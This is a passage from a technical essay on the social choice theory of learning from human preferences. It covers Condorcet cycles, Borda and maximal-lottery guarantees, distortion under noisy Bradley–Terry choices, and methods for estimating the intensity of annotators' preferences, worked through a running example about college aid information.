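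Liu and colleagues present this mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, but it does so only when there is no Condorcet winner. If 51% of annotators prefer one response to every alternative, NLHF always produces that response, however much the other 49% have at stake.

Maximal lotteries have an advantage over Borda because exact duplicates don't affect them. Halpern and colleagues warn, however, that near-duplicates still can. NLHF also has a better worst-case welfare guarantee than RLHF when annotators' choices are noisy.

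### How often is there no Condorcet winner?

How much the choice between these procedures matters depends partly on how often majorities form cycles. Liu and colleagues studied lists of n responses ranked by m annotators, with m at least 3. In the simplest version, all rankings are equally likely and each annotator's ranking is an independent draw. The probability of at least one cycle is then at least

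1 − c₁ × e^(−c₂n)

for some positive constants c₁ and c₂, so it approaches 1 very quickly as the list grows. Liu and colleagues prove the same for the Luce model, where each response x has a positive weight λ(x). An annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from what remains, and so on. The weights must stay within fixed bounds, and the constants now depend on the bounds and on m.

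A list that contains a cycle can still have a Condorcet winner, but a winner also becomes unlikely as the list grows. For a list of n items, the probability of a Condorcet winner shrinks, up to logarithmic factors, in proportion to 1/√n with three annotators, n^(−2/3) with five, and 1/n with any even number.

These results are about small groups of annotators and long lists of responses. In the Luce model, the chance that an annotator ranks x above y is λ(x) / (λ(x) + λ(y)), which is the Bradley–Terry formula. The win rates in the whole population therefore contain no cycles, and the response with the largest weight is the Condorcet winner unless another response ties with it. The cycles come from sampling, because a small group's majorities can differ from the population's by chance, and a long list of similar responses gives this many chances to happen. Pivato's theorem covers the opposite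 case, a short list and a growing population. Neither result establishes how often real populations are divided in ways that produce lasting cycles.

### When everyone agrees and the model does not

The Borda theorem assumes that each response's score can be set independently. Real reward models have to score responses that nobody has compared, so they compute every score from the same parameters, and changing one score changes others. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied a simple version in which a response's reward is a weighted sum of its numerical features. They proved that the fitted reward can violate unanimity by scoring x below y even though every annotator prefers x. This can happen with the usual logistic loss and with a broad class of alternatives.

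Their counterexample uses six responses with two features each: a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1), c = (0, 0), and a near copy of each, called a′, b′ and c′. Both a′ and b′ have slightly less of the first feature than a and b. The third copy, c′, has slightly less of the first feature than c and slightly more of the second, for example (−0.01, 0.005).

Suppose 60% of annotators rank the responses a, a′, b, b′, c′, c from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. Both groups prefer c′ to c, but they disagree about every other pair. The 60% prefer c′ to c because they care a lot about the second feature, and the 40% because they dislike the first feature.

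Twelve of the fifteen pairs compare a member of one near-identical couple with a member of another, and all twelve have a 60/40 split. The scores that fit these pairs best are roughly 0.54 for a and a′, 0.27 for b and b′, and 0 for c and c′. Those scores require a weight of about 0.27 on the first feature and about 0 on the second. Since c′ has less of the first feature, it scores slightly lower than c, even though every annotator prefers c′. Correcting this comparison would make the fit worse on the other pairs.

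Majority labels don't solve this problem. Ge and colleagues show that any rule of this linear kind that uses only majority preferences violates unanimity in some cases. They also construct a version of Copeland's rule, with unanimity as a constraint, that satisfies both unanimity and a form of majority consistency.

This result may not apply to actual chatbots, because developers often train the features along with the weights, and a large network can represent far more than a weighted sum of two numbers. Halpern and colleagues cite work by Hollender and Kraiczy that extends the failure to richer classes of reward, but proving that a failure is possible does not establish how common it is.

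### Following a random annotator

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the Borda theorem. In its model, RLHF on anonymous comparisons gives every person the same welfare as picking a random annotator for each query and doing what that annotator would choose.

Each query in this model offers two responses, x and y. Every person's utility is a weighted sum of the responses' features, and so is the fitted reward. The trained system chooses x with probability σ(r(x) − r(y)). As in the Borda proof, the derivative of the loss must be zero at the best fit, which here means

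average over queries of [σ(r(x) − r(y)) − P(x ≻ y)] × [features of x − features of y] = 0.

A person's welfare depends on how often the system picks x times how much better x is for that person, averaged over queries. That benefit is a weighted sum of the same feature differences, so replacing the system's choice probabilities with the annotators' win rates does not change anyone's average welfare.

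In the colour example, suppose each colour has its own feature, so its score can be fitted freely, and the system faces each of the three pairs once. A person who values red at 1, green at 0.5 and blue at 0 can expect a total of 1.6 units of utility from either the fitted model or random annotators. The model picks red over blue too often (58% of the time instead of 40%), but the other two pairs offset this. The equivalence therefore holds on average over queries, but not necessarily for each one. It also requires that the mix of queries be the same in training and in use, and that the system choose at random with the fitted probabilities.

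This last condition explains the apparent contradiction. The Borda theorem identifies the response with the highest reward, which a fully optimised model will always give. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a system that uses the same fitted reward to randomise between responses. Their equation, when applied to free scores, is the same as the one in the Borda proof.

In the grant example, the fitted score of other content is about 1.39 higher than that of the aid information. Here is what happens if the starting model gives each response half the time:

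| Behaviour | Share of aid information | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Full optimisation (τ near 0) | 0% | 0.080 |
| Random choice at the fitted probabilities (τ = 1) | 20% | 0.104 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 0.140 |
| Always aid information | 100% | 0.200 |

Randomising gives the low-income students some benefit in proportion to their numbers. It still does worse than tossing a coin, because how often the system follows an annotator doesn't depend on how much that annotator has at stake. With τ = 0.1, the odds against the aid information are about a million to one, so a system trained with a small penalty behaves much more like the first row than the second.

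The two kinds of system also differ in whether annotators can manipulate them. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that RLHF gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. In the colour example, the three people who prefer blue could claim to rank green above red. The Borda totals would become 6 for blue, 5 for green and 4 for red, and a fully optimised model would switch from red to blue. If the system instead follows a random annotator on each query, lying can't help, because it matters only when the liar is picked, and then it can only produce a choice the liar likes less. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in their model, lying can't help under RLHF either, provided annotators choose without error.

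But honest reports don't guarantee a good outcome. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that following random annotators can deliver an arbitrarily small fraction of the best achievable welfare, where welfare is measured as the gain over a coin toss. The worst cases arise when a few people care intensely about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite.

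## How much welfare can be lost when only comparisons are seen?

Under the Bradley–Terry model, errors make votes more informative about stakes, because votes largely cancel out among people who care little but not among people with a lot at stake.

In the grant example, the win rate of the aid information is

P(aid ≻ other) = 0.2 × σ(β) + 0.8 × σ(−0.1β).

| Choice precision β | Low-income students who pick aid information | High-income students who pick it | Win rate |
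|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 47.5% | 52.6% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 37.8% | 50.1% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 26.9% | 41.5% |
| No errors | 100% | 0% | 20% |

In every row, four in five students are better off with other content. But when β is below about 5.04, the aid information wins more than half of the comparisons, so it is the Condorcet winner as well as the welfare optimum.

This happens because the logistic curve is almost straight near zero, with a slope of 1/4. For small β, a stake ten times as large moves a person's choice probability about ten times as far from one half, and averaging over people gives

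P(x ≻ y) − 1/2 ≈ (β/4) × [W(x) − W(y)].

At β = 1, this approximation predicts a win rate of 53.0%, close to the true 52.6%. At higher β, the curve flattens for people with large stakes because they already pick the better response nearly every time, so caring more can hardly change their votes.

When noise pushes a win rate close to 50%, measuring it takes many comparisons. About 1,400 comparisons would be enough to distinguish a 52.6% win rate from an even split with 95% confidence. At β = 0.1, the win rate is 50.3%, and the same test would take over 100,000.

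The errors also have to become rarer as stakes rise. If every student misclicked 10% of the time, the aid information would win 26% of comparisons no matter how much the low-income students stood to gain.

### Identical win rates, different welfare

If choice probabilities rose linearly with utility differences, win rates would reveal welfare differences exactly. Suppose a person picks x over y with probability 1/2 + [u(x) − u(y)]/2. The welfare gap of 0.12 then gives the aid information a win rate of 56%, which exceeds 50% by half the gap.

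The logistic curve is not a straight line, and Halpern and colleagues explain that this makes it impossible to identify the better response reliably, even when there are only two. One can always construct populations with the same win rate and different welfare. These three have the same win rate at β = 5:

| Population | Win rate of a over b | Welfare of a | Welfare of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19% gain 1 from a, 81% gain 0.1 from b | 49.5% | 0.190 | 0.081 |
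| 20.8% gain 1 from b, 79.2% gain 0.1 from a | 49.5% | 0.079 | 0.208 |
| Everyone gains 0.0044 from b | 49.5% | 0 | 0.0044 |

We can't distinguish these populations by collecting more data of the same kind. Even a developer who knows the exact win rate doesn't know whether a is more than twice as good as b, less than half as good, or worthless. But we can ask how much welfare a method might lose by choosing without this knowledge.

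### Distortion

Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced a measure of this loss in 2006. The distortion of a method is the largest value, over all populations, of

best achievable welfare / welfare the method delivers.

A method with a distortion of 1 always selects the outcome with the highest welfare, while one with a distortion of 2.5 may achieve as little as 40% of that welfare. Distortion measures the worst case, whereas the simulations by Weber and Merrill measured average performance in assumed electorates.

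When students choose without error in the grant example, majority rule delivers 0.08 instead of 0.20, a ratio of 2.5. If the high-income students gained only 0.001, the ratio would be 250, and it has no upper limit. Researchers therefore usually put everyone on a standard scale, for instance by making each person's utilities add up to 1. Even then, the classical results for error-free rankings of m options are discouraging, as Gölz and colleagues report:

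| Type of voting rule | Distortion |
|---|---|
| Borda, and every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one | Infinite |
| Best rule without randomness | Of order m² |
| Any rule with randomness | At least of order √m |

Borda and Condorcet methods can fail completely. Suppose there are three partisan answers and one neutral answer. Each partisan answer is the favourite of a third of the annotators, and everyone ranks the neutral answer second. The neutral answer beats each rival by two thirds to one third, so it is the Condorcet winner, and it can also have the highest Borda score. But if each annotator gets a utility of 1 from their favourite and almost none from any other answer, the neutral answer has an average welfare near zero, while each partisan answer has about 1/3.

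Plurality avoids this problem. Its winner is the favourite of at least 1/m of the voters, and a person whose utilities add up to 1 values their favourite at 1/m or more. The winner's welfare is therefore at least 1/m², and no option's welfare can exceed 1. By this standard, no deterministic rule beats plurality by more than a constant factor. Gölz and colleagues take this as a sign that the standard is unnatural, since social choice theorists widely disregard plurality. In Merrill's simulations, plurality sometimes did worse than picking an option at random, which suggests why they disregard it.

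The orders of magnitude in these general bounds can also mislead when there are few options. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) computes the exact distortion of randomised rules that, like Borda, give points for each rank. For small numbers of options, the exact values are significantly better than the bounds, and different rules perform best.

A language model can give a practically unlimited number of responses, so a distortion bound that grows with the number of options, m, guarantees very little. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2025) assumes that utilities are weighted sums of d features, and gives bounds that depend on d however many responses there are. If the features of every option are known, a deterministic rule can achieve a worst-case distortion of order d³, and a randomised rule can achieve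 order √d.

### Assuming that preferences are distances

Another way to get better bounds is to assume that people and options are points in a space, and that the distance between a person and an option measures how bad the option is for that person. In this setting, called metric distortion, the distortion of many ordinary voting rules stays below a fixed number however many options there are.

With two options, majority rule never chooses one whose total distance from everyone is more than three times the lowest possible total. A person who is nearly indifferent is about equally far from both options, so their distance from each is at least about half the distance between the options. If a majority of people are nearly indifferent, the total distance to the better option can't approach zero, so the ratio between the two totals stays small.

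Distances must also satisfy the triangle inequality, which rules out many patterns of preference. Gölz and colleagues point out that if one person likes both x and y, anyone else who likes x must also like y. Suppose a high-income student likes both a list of application deadlines and a guide to choosing between expensive private colleges. A low-income student who likes the list would then have to like the guide, but people can easily agree about one response and disagree about another. The assumption is more plausible for voters on a left–right scale than for users of a chatbot.

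### From win rates back to welfare

Gölz and colleagues drop the distances and assume Bradley–Terry choices. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, everyone has the same β, and the developer collects unlimited comparisons. Their bounds don't grow with the number of responses. They rest on a lemma that translates win rates into statements about welfare. Writing h for σ(β) − 1/2, it says that

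h × W(x) − (β/4) × W(y) ≤ P(x ≻ y) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4) × W(x) − h × W(y).

The proof bounds the logistic curve between straight lines. For one person, the difference t = u(x) − u(y) lies between −1 and 1.

- If t is positive, the curve lies below its tangent at zero, so σ(βt) − 1/2 is at most (β/4) × t.
- If t is negative, the curve lies below the line that joins its values at t = −1 and t = 0, so σ(βt) − 1/2 is at most h × t.

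Because h is at most β/4 and utilities are never negative, both limits are at most (β/4) × u(x) − h × u(y). Averaging over people gives the right-hand inequality, and swapping x and y gives the left-hand one.

If x wins at least half of its comparisons with y, the right-hand side can't be negative. The welfare of y is therefore at most D(β) times the welfare of x, where

D(β) = (β/4) / h = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

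At β = 5, D(β) is about 2.53. The winner of a noisy vote between two responses therefore has at least 39% of the loser's welfare.

### A population that defeats every method

No method can guarantee a better ratio than D(β) when each annotator provides a single comparison and there are many possible responses. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a population much like the one in the grant example. A minority has a utility of 1 for response a and 0 for every other response. Everyone else has a utility of 0 for a and a small utility, say 0.1, for every other response.

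At β = 5, a minority of 19.9% makes all the win rates exactly one half. The comparisons are then equivalent to fair coin tosses and don't reveal which response is a. Because relabeling the responses leaves the data looking the same, every method must give some response a probability of at most 1/m, and that response could be a. With many responses, the method then almost always achieves a welfare of 0.080 when 0.199 was available, a ratio of 2.48. This ratio approaches 2.53 if we shrink both the majority's utility and the size of the minority while keeping the win rates at one half.

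When annotators provide two or more comparisons each, this argument no longer covers every method. In the population above, someone who picks a over one response is more likely to pick it over another. If each person's errors are independent, 31% of annotators would pick a both times, compared with 25% if they chose at random, and a sophisticated method could use the difference to find a. But Gölz and colleagues prove that the limit still applies to any method that gives a Condorcet loser a probability of at most 1/m. Borda and maximal lotteries both have this property, so the limit holds for RLHF and NLHF however many comparisons each annotator provides.

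### What maximal lotteries and Borda guarantee

A maximal lottery π, the target of NLHF, wins at least half of its comparisons on average against any opponent, including π*, the choice with the highest welfare. The lemma therefore gives

0 ≤ (β/4) × W(π) − h × W(π*).

The ratio W(π*) / W(π) is therefore at most D(β). No method that sees one comparison per annotator can guarantee a smaller ratio.

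Borda has a weaker guarantee because it compares each response with an average opponent. Write W̄ for the average welfare of the responses that annotators see, x for the Borda winner and x* for the welfare-optimal response. The lemma gives an upper limit on the Borda score of x and a lower limit on that of x*:

Borda(x) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4) × W(x) − h × W̄

Borda(x*) − 1/2 ≥ h × W(x*) − (β/4) × W̄

Since x has the higher score, h × W(x*) is at most (β/4) × W(x) + (β/4 − h) × W̄. The average Borda score is one half, so x scores at least one half, and W̄ is at most D(β) × W(x). Substituting this bound on W̄ shows that W(x*) is at most D(β)² × W(x).

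Borda's true distortion may be lower than this. Gölz and colleagues construct populations in which Borda's distortion exceeds D(β) for every β, and is close to β or higher when β is large. The figures below follow from their formulas.

| β | Chance that a person picks the best response over the worst | Distortion of maximal lotteries | Distortion of Borda, at least | Distortion of Borda, at most |
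|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 3.48 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

When choices are very noisy, the two methods have almost the same guarantee, and both guarantees are close to perfect. The guarantees differ more as choices become less noisy.

These figures apply to RLHF when nothing limits how far training can move the model. They also apply to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

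Leaderboards can have the same problem. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous AI models, and the site fits a Bradley–Terry score to their choices. At β = 5, another model could be 3.48 times as useful to the average user as the top-ranked one. Gölz and colleagues also prove that if the two members of a pair are not sampled independently, the distortion of the fitted scores can be unlimited at any β. This concerns them because Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often.

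### Why the best guarantee can go with the worse choice

In the population described earlier, 19% have a utility of 1 for a and 81% have a utility of 0.1 for each other response. The welfare of a is 0.19, and that of every other response is 0.081. At β = 5, however, a wins only 49.5% of its comparisons with any other response, so it is a Condorcet loser. A maximal lottery therefore never picks a, even though the method has the best possible guarantee.

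The guarantee allows this loss, since 0.19/0.081 is about 2.35, which is less than 2.53. More importantly, a method that chose a here would have to choose it whenever the win rates were the same. Among the three populations with a win rate of 49.5%, picking b loses a factor of 2.35 in the first and nothing in the other two. Picking a loses nothing in the first, but it loses a factor of 2.62 in the second and everything in the third. If we know only the win rate, b is therefore the safer choice.

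Maximal lotteries always elect a Condorcet winner, and in the classical results such rules have infinite distortion. Their distortion is finite at a fixed β because noise can change which response is the Condorcet winner. In the example with three partisan answers, the neutral answer beats each rival by 67% to 33% when people never err. At β = 5, the two thirds of annotators who don't care about a given partisan answer choose at random between it and the neutral one, so the neutral answer's win rate drops to 34% and it becomes a Condorcet loser. As β grows, errors on small stakes become rarer, and noise protects less against electing the neutral answer. D(β) then grows roughly like β/2, without limit, which agrees with the classical result.

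### When the model has to stay close to its starting point

Gölz and colleagues represent the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model as a cap on the KL divergence, and compare each method with the best welfare achievable under that cap. The proof for maximal lotteries still works because the best allowed policy is one of the opponents that NLHF has to match. NLHF's distortion therefore remains at most D(β) for any starting model and any cap.

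RLHF can do much worse, with distortion that grows exponentially in β. The proof uses three kinds of response, a, b and c. A minority that makes up 10/(10 + e^β) of the population has utility 1 for b and 0 for the others. The majority has utility 1 for c, 1/β for a, and 0 for b. At β = 5, the minority is 6.3% of the population, and the welfare of a, b and c is about 0.19, 0.06 and 0.94.

Nearly everyone would be happiest with c, but the starting model almost never produces it, and the cap prevents training from changing that. The model can choose only between a and b. Annotators prefer a to b 69% of the time, and a gives three times the welfare of b. But almost every pair in the comparison data includes some version of c, so the fitted reward depends mainly on how a and b do against c. There, b wins 6.9% of the time because a few annotators like it very much, while a wins 4.8%. The reward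 model therefore scores b higher, and RLHF trains the chatbot to produce it. This reduces welfare by a factor of about 3 at β = 5 and about 220 at β = 10.

The example relies on an extreme mismatch between the responses annotators compare and those the model can produce. At β = 5, the proof gives c a starting probability below 10⁻¹²⁸, although hundreds of versions of c make up most of the responses compared. Such a small probability makes the proof easy, and a milder mismatch may also cause harm. However, we can infer little from the result about training on a model's own responses.

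Oko, Ulichney and colleagues studied how the loss depends on the mismatch between the comparison data and the starting model in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They analyse a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards. B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the comparison data and its probability in the starting model. In a representative range of penalties, distortion is of order β × B, up to logarithmic factors. If annotators compare responses drawn from the starting model itself, distortion is of order β, which is the best possible up to a constant. In a summary for general readers, they describe the loss as moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

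The two results are compatible because, in the exponential example, the logarithm of the ratio for c is exponentially large in β, so a bound of order β × B allows an exponential loss. Together, the results suggest that RLHF's worst failures come from comparing the wrong responses, and developers can partly control which responses are compared. Both RLHF and NLHF still have the loss of order β.

### How much depends on the utility scale

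Distortion is a ratio, so it depends on where we set zero on the utility scale. If we add 1 to everyone's utility for every response, the welfare values of 0.19 and 0.081 become 1.19 and 1.081. The ratio falls from 2.35 to 1.10, although people's choices and the gap of 0.109 don't change. If some responses do harm, their utilities may be negative, and the ratio can become meaningless.

The gap itself, known as regret, does not have this problem, and it is largest in different populations. The ratio comes closest to its limit when the minority is tiny and the majority has very little at stake. If 2.5% gain 1 from a and 97.5% gain 0.01 from b, the ratio is about 2.5, but the gap in welfare is only 0.015. Among two-group populations at β = 5 in which a majority vote fails, the gap can reach about 0.2, for example when 41% gain 1 from a and 59% gain 0.35 from b. A developer who cares about the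 amount of welfare lost should worry more about large, moderately divided groups than the worst-case ratios suggest.

The 0–1 scale also caps each person's stake at 1. We can always fit larger stakes to this scale by dividing all utilities by the largest stake, but we then have to multiply β by the same number. Suppose the 19% in our example gained 10 from a instead of 1, and nothing else changed. They already picked a 99.3% of the time and would now pick it almost always, so a's win rate would rise only from 49.5% to 49.6%. Its welfare would rise tenfold to 1.9, about 23 times that of the majority's choice. On a 0–1 scale, this population has a β of 50, for which D(β) is 25. Noise can thus help distinguish a stake of 0.1 from a stake of 1, but it is almost no help in distinguishing a stake of 1 from a stake of 10.

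Any guarantee therefore depends on our estimate of how precisely people choose when the most is at stake. Gölz and colleagues suppose that a person prefers the worst possible response to the best one 1% of the time. This implies a β of about 4.6 and gives NLHF a distortion of 2.34, a value they consider quite reasonable for a worst case. At an error rate of 0.1%, the distortion would be 3.46. But some errors are slips unrelated to the stakes. If slips account for most of that 1%, the true β is higher and the guarantee is weaker.

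### How much depends on a shared choice precision

People also differ in how well they can judge responses. Someone who reads in a second language, or who is unfamiliar with college finance, may choose less reliably but care just as much about the outcome. The Bradley–Terry formula contains only the product of β and the utility difference, so it can't distinguish a less precise annotator from one with less at stake.

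In the grant example with β = 5 for everyone, the aid information wins 50.1% of comparisons. If β is 1 for the low-income students and 5 for the others, its win rate drops to 44.8%. Swapping the two β values raises the win rate to 57.9%, although the welfare values are the same in all three cases.

We can repeat the proof of the lemma with a different β for each person. The steeper line then depends on the most precise people and the flatter one on the least precise, so the guarantee for maximal lotteries becomes

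(β_max / 4) / (σ(β_min) − 1/2).

With precisions between 1 and 5, the bound is 5.4, more than twice its value for a shared β of 5. It is tight for two responses and grows without limit as β_min approaches zero. In the worst case, a minority with a lot at stake chooses almost at random, while a majority with little at stake chooses carefully.

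## Can a system learn how strongly people care?

Even unlimited comparisons can fail to show which response gives higher welfare, partly because a single answer from each person reveals so little.

Suppose 100 annotators each compare x with y once, and 50 choose x. They may all be indifferent and have clicked at random, or half may gain 1 from x and nothing from y, with the reverse true for the other half. Either population could produce these records. A developer deciding whether to let users choose which kind of answer they get would need to know which population they have, because the choice would raise average welfare from 0.5 to 1 in the divided population but have no effect in the indifferent one.

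Asking everyone the same question again would distinguish indifferent annotators from divided ones. If errors are independent, indifferent annotators repeat their first choice only half the time, while divided annotators always repeat theirs.

### Estimating a spread of scores

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a way to detect such disagreement without asking anyone twice. Their method, distributional preference learning (DPL), estimates a whole distribution of scores for each response instead of a single one. One version gives each response x a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation s(x), and fits them to the comparisons under the assumption that

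P(x ≻ y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[s(x)² + s(y)²]),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, another S-shaped curve. A second, categorical version spreads probability over a fixed list of possible scores. The fitted spread is wide for responses that annotators judge inconsistently.

Siththaranjan and colleagues summarise a whole dataset with r², the variance of the mean scores across responses divided by the total variance, which also includes the spread within each response. This ratio is 1 if the response itself accounts for all the variation in scores, and lower if something unrecorded also affects them.

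They tested DPL on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. Annotators chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The model received the two halves mixed together, with no label showing which criterion applied.

| Training labels | r², mean-and-variance version | r², categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
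| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, mixed | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the mixture. The spread also helped resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed labels scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of these prompts. The categorical version reduced this to 13% when the researchers ranked responses by the bottom 1% of their score distribution instead of the mean. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68% to 66%. Ranking by the mean with the same version gave 32%, so the improvement in jailbreak resistance came from penalising responses with a wide spread.

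DPL can't determine whose stake is larger, because it uses the same anonymous comparisons as ordinary RLHF. If students choose without error in the grant example, the mean-and-variance version places other content 0.84 standard deviations above the aid information, since Φ(0.84) is 0.8. This gap is the same whether the low-income students stand to gain 1 or 0.01. Penalising spread is sensible when the disagreement is about harm, but it can also count against a response that a minority badly needs and everyone else finds useless.

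Later work has mostly looked for richer data.

### Asking for ratings

The simplest alternative is to ask people for a number. Suppose each annotator rates a response x with their true utility, and the developer fits a score r(x) by least squares, which minimises the average of (rating − r(x))². The best r(x) is the average rating of x. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this recovers average utility even though the model has no data on who gave which rating. In the grant example, the aid information scores 0.20 and other content 0.08. Random errors that average out to zero don't change this result.

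They also show that comparisons are enough when people's deviations from a response's average utility are independent across responses and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each one. Ordinary preference learning then ranks responses by average utility. The grant example violates this condition because utilities for the aid information range from 0 to 1, while those for other content range only from 0 to 0.1.

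Ratings work only if everyone uses the scale the same way. Many people may give their favourite response the top mark and the other the bottom mark, even when little is at stake. If all the students did this, the average ratings would be 0.2 for the aid information and 0.8 for other content, the same as the vote shares.

### Several answers from the same person

Linking two answers from the same annotator is a smaller change to data collection. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) use such links to estimate how much utility differences vary between people. They take the chance that an annotator would pick x over y twice and subtract the square of the win rate, which gives the variance of people's choice probabilities. They convert this into an approximate variance of utility differences and use it to correct the usual fit, which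 treats the average of many S-shaped curves as if it were the curve of an average person.

Variance measures the size of a disagreement but not which side has more at stake. Consider two populations with β = 5. In the first, 19.9% of annotators gain 1 from a and the rest gain 0.1 from b. In the second, 19.9% gain 1 from b and the rest gain 0.1 from a. Option a has the higher welfare in the first population and the lower in the second, but in both its win rate is 50% and 31% of annotators would pick it both times if asked twice. Asking a third time would distinguish the populations, since 23.8% would pick a all three times in the first and 19.3% in the second. But annotators may remember their earlier answers and repeat them.

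Asking about different pairs can reveal more, because responses share features. Halpern and colleagues describe two such results for utilities that are weighted sums of features. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis assume Bradley–Terry choices, while Ge, Halpern, Kehne and Vorobeychik assume choices without error. In both settings, under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the distribution of types of people in the population. However, people who never err would give the same answers if all their utilities were ten times as large, so their comparisons can show how they trade one feature against another but not how much they have at stake compared with someone else.

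Best-of-three questions also link several judgements by one person. Suppose a, b and c each win half of their comparisons against the others. If people's utilities for them are independent and follow the same distribution, each is the best of the three a third of the time. But if a and b appeal to the same people almost equally, c is the best about half the time, and a and b about a quarter each. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025), Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that best-of-three answers, unlike pairwise comparisons, identify the means and correlations of utilities in a probit model, which assumes that utilities follow a joint normal distribution.

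Normally distributed utilities meet Pivato's condition, so the majority's choice has the higher welfare. A model that assumes this distribution therefore can't represent the problem we started with, the case of the low-income students.

Disagreement may also come from misunderstanding or indifference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) uses repeated questions to the same annotator and an option to abstain to separate such explanations without assuming a particular choice curve. It argues that developers should find out whether disagreement reflects stable differences between people before trying to balance those differences.

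### How long people take to answer

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this tendency to estimate average utility, using only one timed choice from each anonymous annotator.

They assume the drift-diffusion model, a standard model of quick decisions in psychology. Evidence for and against each option builds up as a random walk that drifts towards the better option at speed v, the difference in the person's utility between the two options. The person decides when the walk reaches a threshold at b or −b. The chance of picking the better option is then σ(2bv), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 2b.

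In the grant example at β = 5, the votes split 50.1 to 49.9, so they contain almost no information, while the response times contain much more. A low-income student takes 2.5 units of time on average, and a high-income student takes 6.1. Choices of the aid information therefore take 4.7 units on average, compared with 6.1 for choices of other content.

Echenique and colleagues derive a weight w(t) for each response time t, which is roughly b/t for very fast answers and close to zero for very slow ones. They count each choice as +1 or −1, multiply it by its weight, and average the results. The expected value of this average equals the average utility difference, whatever the distribution of preferences. In the grant example, it would be 0.12 in favour of the aid information.

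The calculation requires the threshold b, which can also be estimated from response times. Even someone with a strong preference has to get from the starting point to the threshold, so how rare extremely fast answers are depends mainly on b. With enough data, the method finds the response with the highest welfare, so its distortion is 1, compared with at least D(β) when each person makes a single untimed choice.

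This guarantee is fragile because everyone must share the same threshold and the estimate of b relies on the fastest answers. If even 1% of annotators clicked instantly without reading, the estimated threshold would shrink towards zero as the data grew. Echenique and colleagues discuss how to adjust for the time people need to take in the options, but when annotators compare two long chatbot answers, reading may take up most of the response time.

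The researchers tested the method on data from an existing experiment in which 98 people chose between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They tried to recover the participants' average trade-off between money and delay from anonymous choices. With 5,000 choices, the estimate had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the target, where 1 means the trade-off is exactly right. The usual method levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. The improvement is small, and the test is weak evidence about stakes, because the researchers computed the target by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to each participant's choices. Standard datasets of chatbot comparisons don't yet include response times.

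### Keeping track of who answered

If developers know which type of person gave each label, they can have every type judge every pair. Shirali and colleagues show that developers can then recover average utility from the cases where everyone agrees.

The Bradley–Terry curve has the property that σ(t)/σ(−t) = e^t. If several people judge the same pair independently, we can multiply these ratios to compare the chances of the two possible unanimous votes:

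P(all choose x) / P(all choose y) = exp(β × sum of their utility differences).

Suppose one low-income student and four high-income students compare the aid information with other content, with β = 5. The exponent is 5 × (1 − 4 × 0.1) = 3, so a unanimous vote for the aid information is about 20 times as likely as a unanimous vote against it. But only about 2% of such groups would be unanimous, and none would be if the students never made errors.

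Shirali and colleagues prove that direct methods such as DPO cannot avoid this waste. With more than three types of user and Bradley–Terry choices, any direct method of the usual form that reliably finds the best policy must ignore every case of disagreement. Developers can avoid the waste by training a separate reward model for each type of user and averaging the scores, but this requires more training and storage.

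In an experiment with Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, the researchers simulated three types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. The reward model agreed with the true average reward in 89.6% of test cases when trained on anonymous labels and 93.9% when trained on unanimous labels. For DPO, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. To get unanimous labels, the researchers drew simulated labels for each pair until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

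### Consistency looks like intensity

Even if we know who gave each label, we can't separate a person's stake from their choice precision, because a Bradley–Terry model fitted to their choices gives only the product of the two.

Suppose β is 2 for the low-income students and 6 for the high-income students. A low-income student then picks the aid information 88% of the time, and we infer a utility difference of 2. A high-income student picks other content 65% of the time, and we infer a difference of 0.6. The weighted totals are 0.2 × 2 = 0.40 for the aid information and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for other content, so the average of the fitted utilities favours the wrong response. With these students' true utility differences, this happens whenever β for the high-income students is more than 2.5 times β for the low-income students.

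More comparisons from the same people would only measure the same products more accurately. Rescaling everyone's utilities to the same range removes differences in stakes along with differences in precision.

Response times can partly solve this problem. In the drift-diffusion model, a higher threshold makes people slower and more consistent, while a stronger preference makes them faster and more consistent. With many timed answers from each person, we could estimate individual thresholds. But the model assumes that everyone's random walk is equally noisy. A student who struggles with the language of the responses may get noisier evidence, which we would mistake for a weaker preference.

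### When stated intensity counts

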